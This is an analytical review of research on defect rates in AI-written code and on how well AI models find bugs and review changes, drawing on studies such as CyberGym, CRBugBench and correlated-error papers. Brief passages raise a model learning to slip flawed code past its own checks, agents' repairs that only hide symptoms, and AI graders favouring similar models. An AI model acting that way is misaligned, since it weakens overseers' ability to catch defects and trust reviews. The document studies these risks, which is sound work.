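CodeRabbit couldn't confirm whether a person or AI wrote each pull request. It counted every pull request without signs of AI as human, so its human group probably contains some AI code. If AI code really is worse, this mixing would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement ends by inviting readers to try its product. I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, but the excess of logic errors is large enough to take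 seriously.

Following the same projects over time gives a fairer comparison. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if scanner warnings rose by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 15% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30% (1.50/1.15).

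Adopting Cursor raised warnings by an estimated 30.3% and complexity by an estimated 41.6%. (The complexity measure is related to McCabe's but also penalises nesting, such as a loop inside a loop.) But these are totals for whole projects, and adopting Cursor also made the projects grow faster, at least for the first two months. When the team used another statistical model to separate out the effect of size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. So Cursor seems to have increased the amount of code and made it somewhat more complex, without much change in the number of warnings per line.

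Scanner warnings are only a rough guide to defects, since many are false alarms and many bugs trigger none. The evidence is also ageing, because most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Programmers in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, so He and colleagues measured the effect of adding Cursor to the normal practice of the time rather than comparing AI with people.

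### How long merged code lasts

Another approach is to see how soon the code is changed, since developers might rewrite AI agents' code sooner if it were full of bugs. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, up to the end of 2025.

Lewis's *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds* summarises an early version of a study, which found that developers modified agents' code about 15% less often than human code. In the revised version, an agent's line is 17% less likely to be modified at any given moment than a human line in the same project, if every pull request counts equally. If every line counts equally instead, a few enormous pull requests dominate the result, and the difference shrinks to 9% and could easily be chance.

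Code can also last because nobody has noticed its defects. The shop's `page_count` might survive for years if no customer reports a blank page. Rahman and colleagues therefore looked at why developers changed the code. Bug fixes accounted for 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. Adjusting for the lower modification rate of agents' code gives 0.83 × 35.6/32.5, or 0.91, which suggests that agents' code needed slightly fewer bug fixes overall. The calculation is rough because the percentages are based on sets of changes and the modification rate is based on lines.

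The labels are also rough, because the researchers identified bug fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "crash" in developers' descriptions of their changes. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), compared this method with human judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the keywords scored 0.38 and language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree with each other.

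The follow-up repeated the survival analysis in 88 ways. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub's Copilot, almost every version pointed towards longer survival than for human code, though many of the differences could be chance. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. Only 3 did after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, and randomly shuffling the labels produced the same number.

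This helps explain why other studies reach different conclusions. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code changed more over time than human code. Rahman and colleagues describe two other studies. In one, by Xia and Miller, agents' code lasted about as long as human code but received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. In the other, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. Rahman and colleagues also applied five published methods to their own data and could change each result by altering a single choice.

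The survival studies are therefore good evidence that developers don't throw away most AI code soon after merging it. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI code has somewhat more or fewer bugs than human code.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Veracode used only tasks where it is easy to make a security mistake, and Zhao and colleagues used only tasks that a human developer had got wrong. Most changes to a real project are less risky, so a model could fail most of the security tests and still write ordinary features that last as long as a human developer's. A vulnerability like the one in the password check also wouldn't cause anyone to replace the code until somebody discovered it.

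An automated reviewer's errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose human and AI code both contain 5 defects per thousand lines, and the reviewer finds 4 of them in each. It also raises 2 false alarms per thousand lines of human code but 6 per thousand lines of AI code, because the AI ignores the project's usual style. The reviewer will then report 6 issues per thousand lines of human code and 10 per thousand lines of AI code. That is about 1.7 times as many, the same ratio as CodeRabbit's, even though both contain equally many defects per line. Nobody knows whether this happened in CodeRabbit's study, and nobody can rule it out without a measure of the reviewer's precision.

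Studies of merged code leave out the code that developers rejected. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues selected, developers had merged about 50% of the agents' pull requests and 76% of the human ones. The worst agent code may therefore be missing from the comparison, so the study is more relevant to what gets through review than to what models first write. Developers may also give agents easier jobs. The researchers partly allowed for this by comparing fixes with fixes and features with features. Doing so barely changed the result for supervised agents, but one fix can be far harder than another.

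It is also often unclear who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% and some of them in another 22%. An agent's code may look better because a person has already repaired it.

Counting published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code would bring the evidence closer to real harm, but the count would probably be too low. Much AI code carries no label, so its vulnerabilities would count as flaws in human-written code, and new code has had less time for anyone to find its flaws. Even with a complete count, calculating vulnerability density would require an estimate of how much AI code is in use.

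Finally, the studies cover different generations of models. Most of the evidence from real projects concerns code from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in any of the set-task studies is GPT-5.5, and newer ones have since replaced it.

### Trends in density and intricacy

AI-written code showed little sign of becoming more secure up to mid-2026. Veracode's average score rose by one point to 56%, which is too small a change to interpret. Its breakdown by model size must cover a different set of models, because it gives 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, which cannot average 56%. The top score fell from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in 2025 to 68% for GPT-5.5, a difference of only about three of the 80 tasks. Models that reason before answering scored somewhat higher than those that don't, at 56% against 51%. Veracode suggests that reasoning may help them catch unsafe code before they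 submit it.

A more capable model can leave more security holes in working code. Using the same agent software on tasks set by Zhao and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working features in 18.3% of tasks, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 37.1%. For both models, only about 35% of the working features were secure, so the number that worked but had a security hole rose from about 12 per 100 tasks to about 24. Developers would probably have discarded features that didn't work, but they might well have merged these.

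Ordinary bugs may be declining, though the evidence is thinner. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, successive OpenAI models passed more rounds, while successive versions of Claude Opus made no clear progress:

| Model | Rounds with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
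| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Real projects also show a hint of improvement. Among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines were 30% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given moment, compared with 17% over the whole period. Anthropic judges that the code its Claude models write is now on par with human code. But none of these studies establishes a trend in defect density, because none uses the same detector to measure defects per thousand lines of real AI code at two dates.

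The models differ more clearly in the intricacy of their code. The table's last column gives the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. On both this measure and erosion, OpenAI's models improved considerably over four releases, while Claude Opus got slightly worse over three. Simple instructions also had a large effect, so tangled code doesn't seem inevitable when AI writes it.

In human-led projects, any change so far is small. Orlanski and colleagues found 321 projects with enough history to compare before and after January 2024, around when AI assistance became common. Of these, 59% were more eroded afterwards, but the typical increase was 0.014, about half of what an agent adds in a single round. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of all the human projects they studied, so AI may have had little to do with the increase.

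## How well models find bugs that are already known

Measuring the share of bugs a model catches requires code with known bugs, and past fixes provide many examples. Researchers can give a model the version of a program from just before a bug was fixed and see whether the model reports that bug. On CyberGym, the best-known benchmark (standard set of test tasks) of this kind, top scores rose from 18% to 86% in about a year. Models do much worse when they aren't told what to look for.

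### How a repair becomes a test

A repair often changes more than the faulty lines. If the developer who fixes `page_count` also tidies up the page footer function, labelling every changed function as faulty will wrongly include the footer. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in four older datasets labelled this way, only 25% to 60% of the functions marked as vulnerable really were. If a model correctly called the others safe, those answers would be scored as wrong.

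Leaked answers raise scores, since a model may have trained on the published fix. Some older datasets also contained exact copies of the same function in their training and test sets, affecting 18.9% of the test functions in the worst case.

Real programs also contain bugs that aren't on the researcher's list. A model that misses a listed bug, such as a blank page, but finds a more serious unlisted one, such as leaked orders, scores zero. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had agents reproduce known bugs, and 759 of the agents' inputs crashed even the repaired versions of the programs. The benchmark counts such inputs as failures, but some of them exposed 18 incomplete repairs, and others led to about ten bugs that nobody had reported.

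The US defence research agency DARPA planted new bugs for its AI Cyber Challenge. This avoids wrong labels and leaked answers, but planted bugs may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

### Single functions, 2023–2024

Early tests mostly showed a model one function and asked whether it was vulnerable. Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset of this kind, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Answering "safe" every time would be right 97% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless here. A common alternative is the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

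**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 68.26% on one of the older datasets but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. The hardest part of PrimeVul paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on these pairs, even when it reasoned step by step.

Those models are long out of date, but some of the difficulty came from the test, which showed them one function at a time. A function that fetches a customer's orders, for example, is safe only if another function has already checked the login, and nobody could tell that from the first function alone. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that newer open models, including OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, still struggle to recognise vulnerable snippets without the rest of the program. A fairer test gives the model all of a project's files, known as its repository.

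### CyberGym

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects whose median size is about 387,000 lines of code. The bugs all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. In the main test, an agent receives the code from just before the bug was repaired and a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The programs contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. An input counts as a success if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

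In one task, the description named a function that reads image files and said that it fails if a certain section of the file is shorter than 5 bytes. An agent running GPT-4.1 found the function, worked out how the section was laid out and located a sample image among the project's own test files. Its first altered image did not cause a crash. After the agent added one more byte, the program read past the end of its memory and crashed.

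| Model | Released | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 22.0% (on 300 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% |

The first two scores come from Wang and colleagues. Anthropic reported the next three, which are transcribed on a web page also titled *CyberGym*. The last two appear in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security work that OpenAI released only to verified defenders. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

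Not all of the rise is due to better models. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a listing from February 2026, gives GPT-5 a score of 39.4% with one agent program and 60.2% with another, compared with its original 22.0%. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Anthropic's scores are based on one attempt per task, but Wang and colleagues count a task as solved on the benchmark's public leaderboard if any of several attempts succeeds.

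Models may also have seen the answers in training, which is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on bugs that became public before and after its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier bugs and 12.5% of the later ones, so it apparently wasn't relying on memory. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, which could be chance because there were only 142 later bugs. Nobody can repeat this comparison for the models at the top of the table, because CyberGym's newest bug dates from April 2025 and even Claude Opus 4.5 has training data up to May 2025.

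The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because those are what sanitizers detect. It leaves out bugs like the blank page and the leaked orders, which wouldn't cause a crash.

### Without the description

A more serious limitation is that CyberGym's main test gives the agent a description of the bug, which a reviewer of new code wouldn't have. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. Endor Labs, a security company, objects that CyberGym and similar tests mostly measure how well models reproduce bugs.

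*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this harder version, with 920 known bugs from 139 projects. The agent receives only the code and the tools to build it. It has 90 minutes and $10 of computing to find a bug, produce an input that triggers it and write a repair. The older model in each pair below attempted only the first 615 tasks.

| Model | Made the program crash | Found and repaired the listed bug |
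|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |

Scores rose as strikingly within a few months as they did on CyberGym, but they are far lower. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% when given a description of the bug. Without one, and with no spending limit, it found and repaired the listed bug in 26.2% of tasks. Difficulty with repair explains little of this gap, because the same model fixed the bug 85.8% of the time when Shi and colleagues supplied an input that crashed the program.

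Neither column of the table is a catch rate. Suppose a program contains five equally easy-to-find bugs, one of which is the listed bug, and an agent always finds one bug and then stops. It will make the program crash every time and hit the listed bug 20% of the time. The first column would show 100%, which greatly overstates the agent's catch rate of 20%. The second would show 20%, which greatly understates the agent's ability if it could have found all five by continuing. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents for as many bugs as they can find, which would come closer to what a security team wants.

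Removing the spending limit raised the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced a crash from 39.7% to 66.3%. Retrying a failed task helps much less. Shi and colleagues report that agents overwhelmingly failed again unless they received feedback on what had gone wrong. Trying a different model is more promising. In the original CyberGym tests, the best single model solved 17.9% of the tasks, but 27.2% were solved by at least one of the eleven models.

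### From crashes to code review

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early model trained specifically to criticise code. People inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that human raters preferred. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. OpenAI has since moved code review into its general coding agent, Codex. CriticGPT was given only a question and an answer, while the Codex reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can search a whole repository and run the code.

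In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested Codex and three other AI reviewers on 184 past pull requests to see how often they raised the same concerns as the human reviewers, who had left 234 usable comments. Earlier benchmarks often measured this by comparing the comments' wording, which can miss agreement. In one case, Codex and a human reviewer both noticed that a function would fail on a malformed keyboard layout, but a standard measure of word overlap gave Codex's comment 0 out of 100. Khan and colleagues, who surveyed 99 papers on code review, also recommend tests that run the code.

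Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model turn each human comment into a small test that failed on the original change and passed once a developer had addressed the comment. Each AI reviewer then commented on the change, and a separate coding agent revised the code to follow those comments. If the revised code passed the test, the reviewer had raised the human's concern clearly enough for the agent to act on it.

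Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four passed. That figure would have been about 69% if their misses had been unrelated, so the tools tended to miss the same problems. Some of this overlap probably comes from concerns that no outsider could guess, such as a project's unwritten conventions.

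The human reviewers scored 100%, but only because the tests came from their own comments. Tests built from the AI tools' comments would have given the tools 100%. Many of the human comments also aren't about defects, and 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code rather than run it. In one pull request, a human reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit. Claude Code flagged the 200-character limit as too short but suggested a longer one, so it failed. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38.1%.

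Claude Code led partly because it made more comments, 7.3 per pull request compared with 1.8 for Codex. Per hundred comments, Codex passed about 15 tests and Claude Code about 6.

### Sashiko and the question of false alarms

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, usually add a "Fixes" label to a bug fix, naming the change that caused the bug. Google's AI reviewer Sashiko reviewed changes that had passed human review and later needed such a fix. It caught about 50% of these bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed, according to *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.

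This figure is more useful than most because it measures what an AI reviewer adds to the existing checks. Catching half of the bugs those checks miss would halve the number that get through, which is enough to offset a doubling of the code. But the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and Sashiko may be worse at finding bugs that nobody has noticed.

Another LWN reader, iabervon, objected that the test ignores false alarms. Sashiko's catch rate would be 50% whether it had raised 5 false alarms or 500. The concern is that false alarms can cause bugs as well as waste time, since a convincing but mistaken comment may lead a developer to "repair" correct code. With enough such comments, a tool that catches half of all bugs could still make the code worse.

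Paf replied that, in his own use, Sashiko had not yet been wrong when it firmly identified something as a bug. Its more tentative comments were less reliable, though they often pointed to code that was hard to read. One user's experience isn't enough to establish a false alarm rate, and changes without a "Fixes" label can't serve as bug-free examples because they may contain bugs that nobody has found. To measure the rate, people would have to judge a random sample of Sashiko's comments one by one.

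In a small check of the four tools Zhang and colleagues studied, two people judged 92 comments on six pull requests and found 84% useful. "Useful" included suggestions for improvement as well as real defects, so the share of comments that identified real bugs could be lower.

Some benchmarks penalize false alarms. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write flawed versions of real changes, then mixed 2,250 flawed changes with 250 bug-free ones, for which the correct response is "No comment". The bug-free changes count for only a tenth of the score, so a reviewer that reported a problem in every change could still score 90%.

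### Fixed tests and growing code

The share of CyberGym tasks that models failed fell almost sixfold, from 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 14% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the miss rate on new code had fallen as much, the volume of code could have grown almost sixfold without more bugs being missed, provided the number of bugs per line stayed the same. But CyberGym's tasks don't change, so if the programs people write today are larger or more complex than those in the benchmark, the share of bugs that models catch in them could stagnate while the score continues to rise.

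The tests also give every task an agent's full attention, which a company may not do for every change. As prices fall, the cost of running a model is less likely to be the reason. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, the top score on November 5, 2026 was 80.36%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.86% at $5.11 per test, and the much smaller MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at 5 cents.

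In an evaluation by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found a crash and wrote a repair that passed the project's tests in about 606 tasks (65.9%). A small fraction of the agents' repairs only hid the symptom, so Shi and colleagues recommend reviewing all of them before use. Each bug that an agent finds and repairs therefore adds a change for someone to review.

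## What happens to review when code is larger or written by AI

Rising scores on known bugs don't show whether a reviewer handles AI-written code or a two-thousand-line change as well as a small change written by a person.

### OpenAI's reviewer on human and AI code

In the most direct comparison, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's code reviewer on code written by people and code written by Codex. The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model given different tasks.

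GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training the model specifically for review improved it further.

OpenAI doesn't want the reviewer to report everything it suspects, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

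**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose that catching the shop's blank page saves 60 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the comment has a 70% chance of being right, it saves an expected 0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 26 minutes. At 20% it loses 14 minutes, and it breaks even at 37.5%. If the comment is about the leaked orders and catching them saves 600 minutes, it breaks even at about 5%. A reviewer that comments only when it expects to save time will therefore withhold many of its doubtful reports of minor bugs, so it will report fewer bugs than it can detect.

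To see how much computing a review needs, Trębacz and colleagues collected issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. They varied how much reasoning GPT-5.1-Codex could do before answering. It found a large share of the serious issues even with little computing compared with what writing the code had taken. But recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as computing was reduced.

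A lower catch rate for AI code matters because AI's share of new code is rising. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the defects in human code and 70% of those in AI code. If AI's share of all defects rose from 20% to 80%, the overall catch rate would fall from 78% to 72%. The reviewer would miss about 27% more defects, even if the total number of defects stayed the same.

The experiment doesn't show why Codex's code was harder to review. Codex can run its code and fix the obvious failures before review, so the remaining bugs may be more subtle. Or the reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs as the writer. The test set would probably hide part of that problem, because it contains only issues that an earlier model found and so leaves out bugs that every version of the model misses.

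In everyday use, the difference between reviewing AI-written and human-written code looks modest. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective and that oversight hasn't meaningfully weakened.

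That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The share of comments that lead to changes is a rough measure of precision, and a reviewer could miss half the bugs in Codex's code without lowering that share. Authors may also ignore correct comments, perhaps more often when they didn't write the code themselves. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI also has no direct measure of whether a model is learning to get flawed code past its own checks.

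AI-written code seems to take people more effort to review too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

### Larger changes

The best evidence on size comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged. The other half had escaped review and were reported later. To identify the change that introduced each escaped bug, the researchers looked up which change had last edited the lines that the fix later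 altered.

The AI reviewer receives the change, its description, and the project as it was at the time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists problems in order of severity, and it succeeds if a majority of three AI models judge that one of the top five matches the known bug. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

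Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, caught 71.9%. The share missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1%, so the volume of code could grow by 86% without more bugs being missed, if the code were otherwise unchanged. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, although only the first five comments count.

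These gains are smaller where the code is harder to review. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how features of the project, the change and the bug affect the chance that a reviewer catches the bug. Reviewers did worse on larger changes, on changes that mixed different kinds of material, and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. Some failures came from trusting a misleading code comment or description of the change. That could be a particular problem if one model writes the code, the comments and the description, since all three may contain the same misunderstanding.

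The researchers also built 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Scores on these were up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source tasks, partly because more of the bugs can't be recognised from the changed lines alone. Leaked fixes may also have raised the open-source scores, but not the private ones. Scores on the private code still rose from one model to the next.

AI reviewers can catch some of the bugs they missed by using more computing, but the added cost varies widely. Telling them to explore the project more thoroughly raised the catch rate by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost 10% more. Using several agents added 4.7 points but cost more than five times as much. Raising one model's reasoning effort increased its catch rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

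Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) found a much steeper decline with size in a smaller study, *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Their team includes an employee of a code review vendor. They tested five models on 150 changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall), but its score fell from 0.657 on changes under 10 lines to 0.043 on changes over 150 lines.

Size probably explains little of that drop. The small changes were nearly all artificial, each with one planted bug, while the large ones were all real. The researchers also labeled the bugs in the real changes automatically, by treating whatever lines a fix had altered as faulty. Haiku scored 0.066 on those 50 real changes, but 0.364 on 50 other real pull requests where people had written the list of problems to find. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from poor labels.

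### Anthropic's findings per line

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 product announcement, gives figures from the company's own pull requests. The system it announces sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each change, then checks their reports to remove false alarms. Larger changes get more agents.

Of the changes with more than 1,000 lines, 84% received at least one finding, and the average was 7.5 findings per change. For changes with fewer than 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The larger changes received far more findings each but fewer per line. They averaged fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines, while the small changes averaged more than 10.

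The real gap is probably wider than these limits. If the typical large change has 2,000 lines and the typical small one has 25, the system reports 3.75 findings per thousand lines in large changes and 20 in small ones. The system may review large changes less thoroughly. For example, if both kinds contain 25 defects per thousand lines, it catches 15% of them in large changes and 80% in small ones. Alternatively, large changes may have fewer defects per line. If the system catches 80% of defects in both, large changes contain about 4.7 defects per thousand lines and small ones contain 25.

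There are good reasons to expect a lower density in large changes. They often include a lot of routine material, such as tests, renamed functions and tool-generated files. A small change is more likely to be a delicate edit to code that many other parts depend on. In one of Anthropic's examples, a single changed line would have broken a live service's login system.

The counting also favours small changes. Anthropic describes a review of a change to storage software in which the system found that an old bug in nearby code was erasing encryption keys. If such findings count towards the total, the bugs counted for a ten-line change can include those in hundreds of lines around it.

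False alarms are a less likely explanation, because Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some incorrect ones without marking them. Given the results on CRBugBench, some of the difference probably comes from less thorough review of large changes, even with the extra agents. Anthropic could find out how much by splitting large changes into small pieces and checking whether the system finds more when it reviews them again.

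### More context, worse reviews

Larger programs also give a reviewer more surrounding code to consider. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether seeing more of it helps. The benchmark has 350 pull requests with comments from human reviewers, and eight models reviewed 100 of them under three conditions. In the first, a model saw the change and a short summary, about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The second added related code, for about 2,200 tokens, and the third also added outlines of the tests, for about 2,500.

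All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the least. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale that rewards finding the human reviewers' issues and penalises invented ones. Most of the drop came with the first increase in context, and two models recovered slightly with the second. With the least context, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised.

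On issues that a reviewer can understand only by looking at the surrounding code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when that code was added. This is surprising because the added code should have helped most with these issues. Kumar suggests that it drew the models' attention away from the changed lines.

Another explanation is that the extra material may have displaced part of the change under review. The target mix gave the change about 40% of the space, and the whole package grew by only 500 tokens. The experiment also doesn't test how models cope with large programs, because 2,500 tokens is tiny compared with a real project.

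OpenAI, by contrast, found that access to the whole repository improved review. The two results are compatible if it matters who chooses the context. Kumar gave every model a fixed package of context and no way to look further, while OpenAI's reviewer could search for what it needed and run the code to test a suspicion. Yang and colleagues also found that encouraging exploration helped, which suggests that reviewers benefit from context they look for themselves.

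### Position, spread and intricacy

Older models had trouble with long files even when nothing else made the code difficult. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), researchers placed known vulnerabilities at different points in files of different sizes. Models found fewer of them as the files grew, but position mattered even more than file length, and flaws near the end were the hardest to find. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the best results in the first quarter of a program and the worst in the last. An agent that opens a file piece by piece may avoid this weakness.

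Bugs that involve several lines are harder for models to locate than bugs in a single line. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. When a file had three or more faulty lines, the models located all of them in fewer than 10% of cases, even with ten attempts. They were better at finding some of the lines, which can be enough to alert a developer. A written bug report helped mainly when only one or two lines were faulty.

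When the relevant code is spread across functions, a checker that sees only part of it may also report bugs that don't exist. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined 5,896 false alarms and traced 861 (14.6%) to missing context from other functions. The models also often failed to work out the order in which a program's steps would run when it had complicated branches and loops.

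There is less evidence on intricacy itself. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a simple classifier given only standard measurements of the code. The classifier found vulnerabilities about as well as the models. Altering the code to change one of these measurements tended to shift the models' verdicts too. This suggests that the verdicts depended partly on whether code looked risky, which would cause false alarms in intricate code and missed bugs in simple code like the shop's `page_count`.

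More capable models seem to handle intricate code better. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) found 608 functions that only a large model judged correctly and 370 that only a much smaller model did. The two groups differed most clearly in logical complexity, including McCabe's cyclomatic measure, and the small model failed mainly on the more complex functions. Intricacy therefore lowers the catch rate, but perhaps by less with each generation of models, though none of these studies measures how much less.

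### Whether models make the same mistakes

Repeated reviews can't remove blind spots that a reviewer shares with the writer, so it matters how often different models fail on the same things.

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. A standard measure is

**(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

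where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. If one model wrote the answers and the other checked them by solving the problems itself, more than half of the writer's errors would get through, instead of a tenth.

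Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Applying it to 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded model's accuracy.

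*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

If this trend applies to code review, models' checks on one another will become less independent as the models improve. But both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. A model reviewing code can also run the program with an order history of 20 and see the blank page, even if it would have written the same bug itself.

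### A fresh start or a different model

Only a few experiments have tested this on code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The reviewers looking for these errors included Claude in the same conversation, Claude in a new one and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Claude's F1 score for reviewing its own work was 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, which wasn't significantly better than Claude's score in a new conversation.

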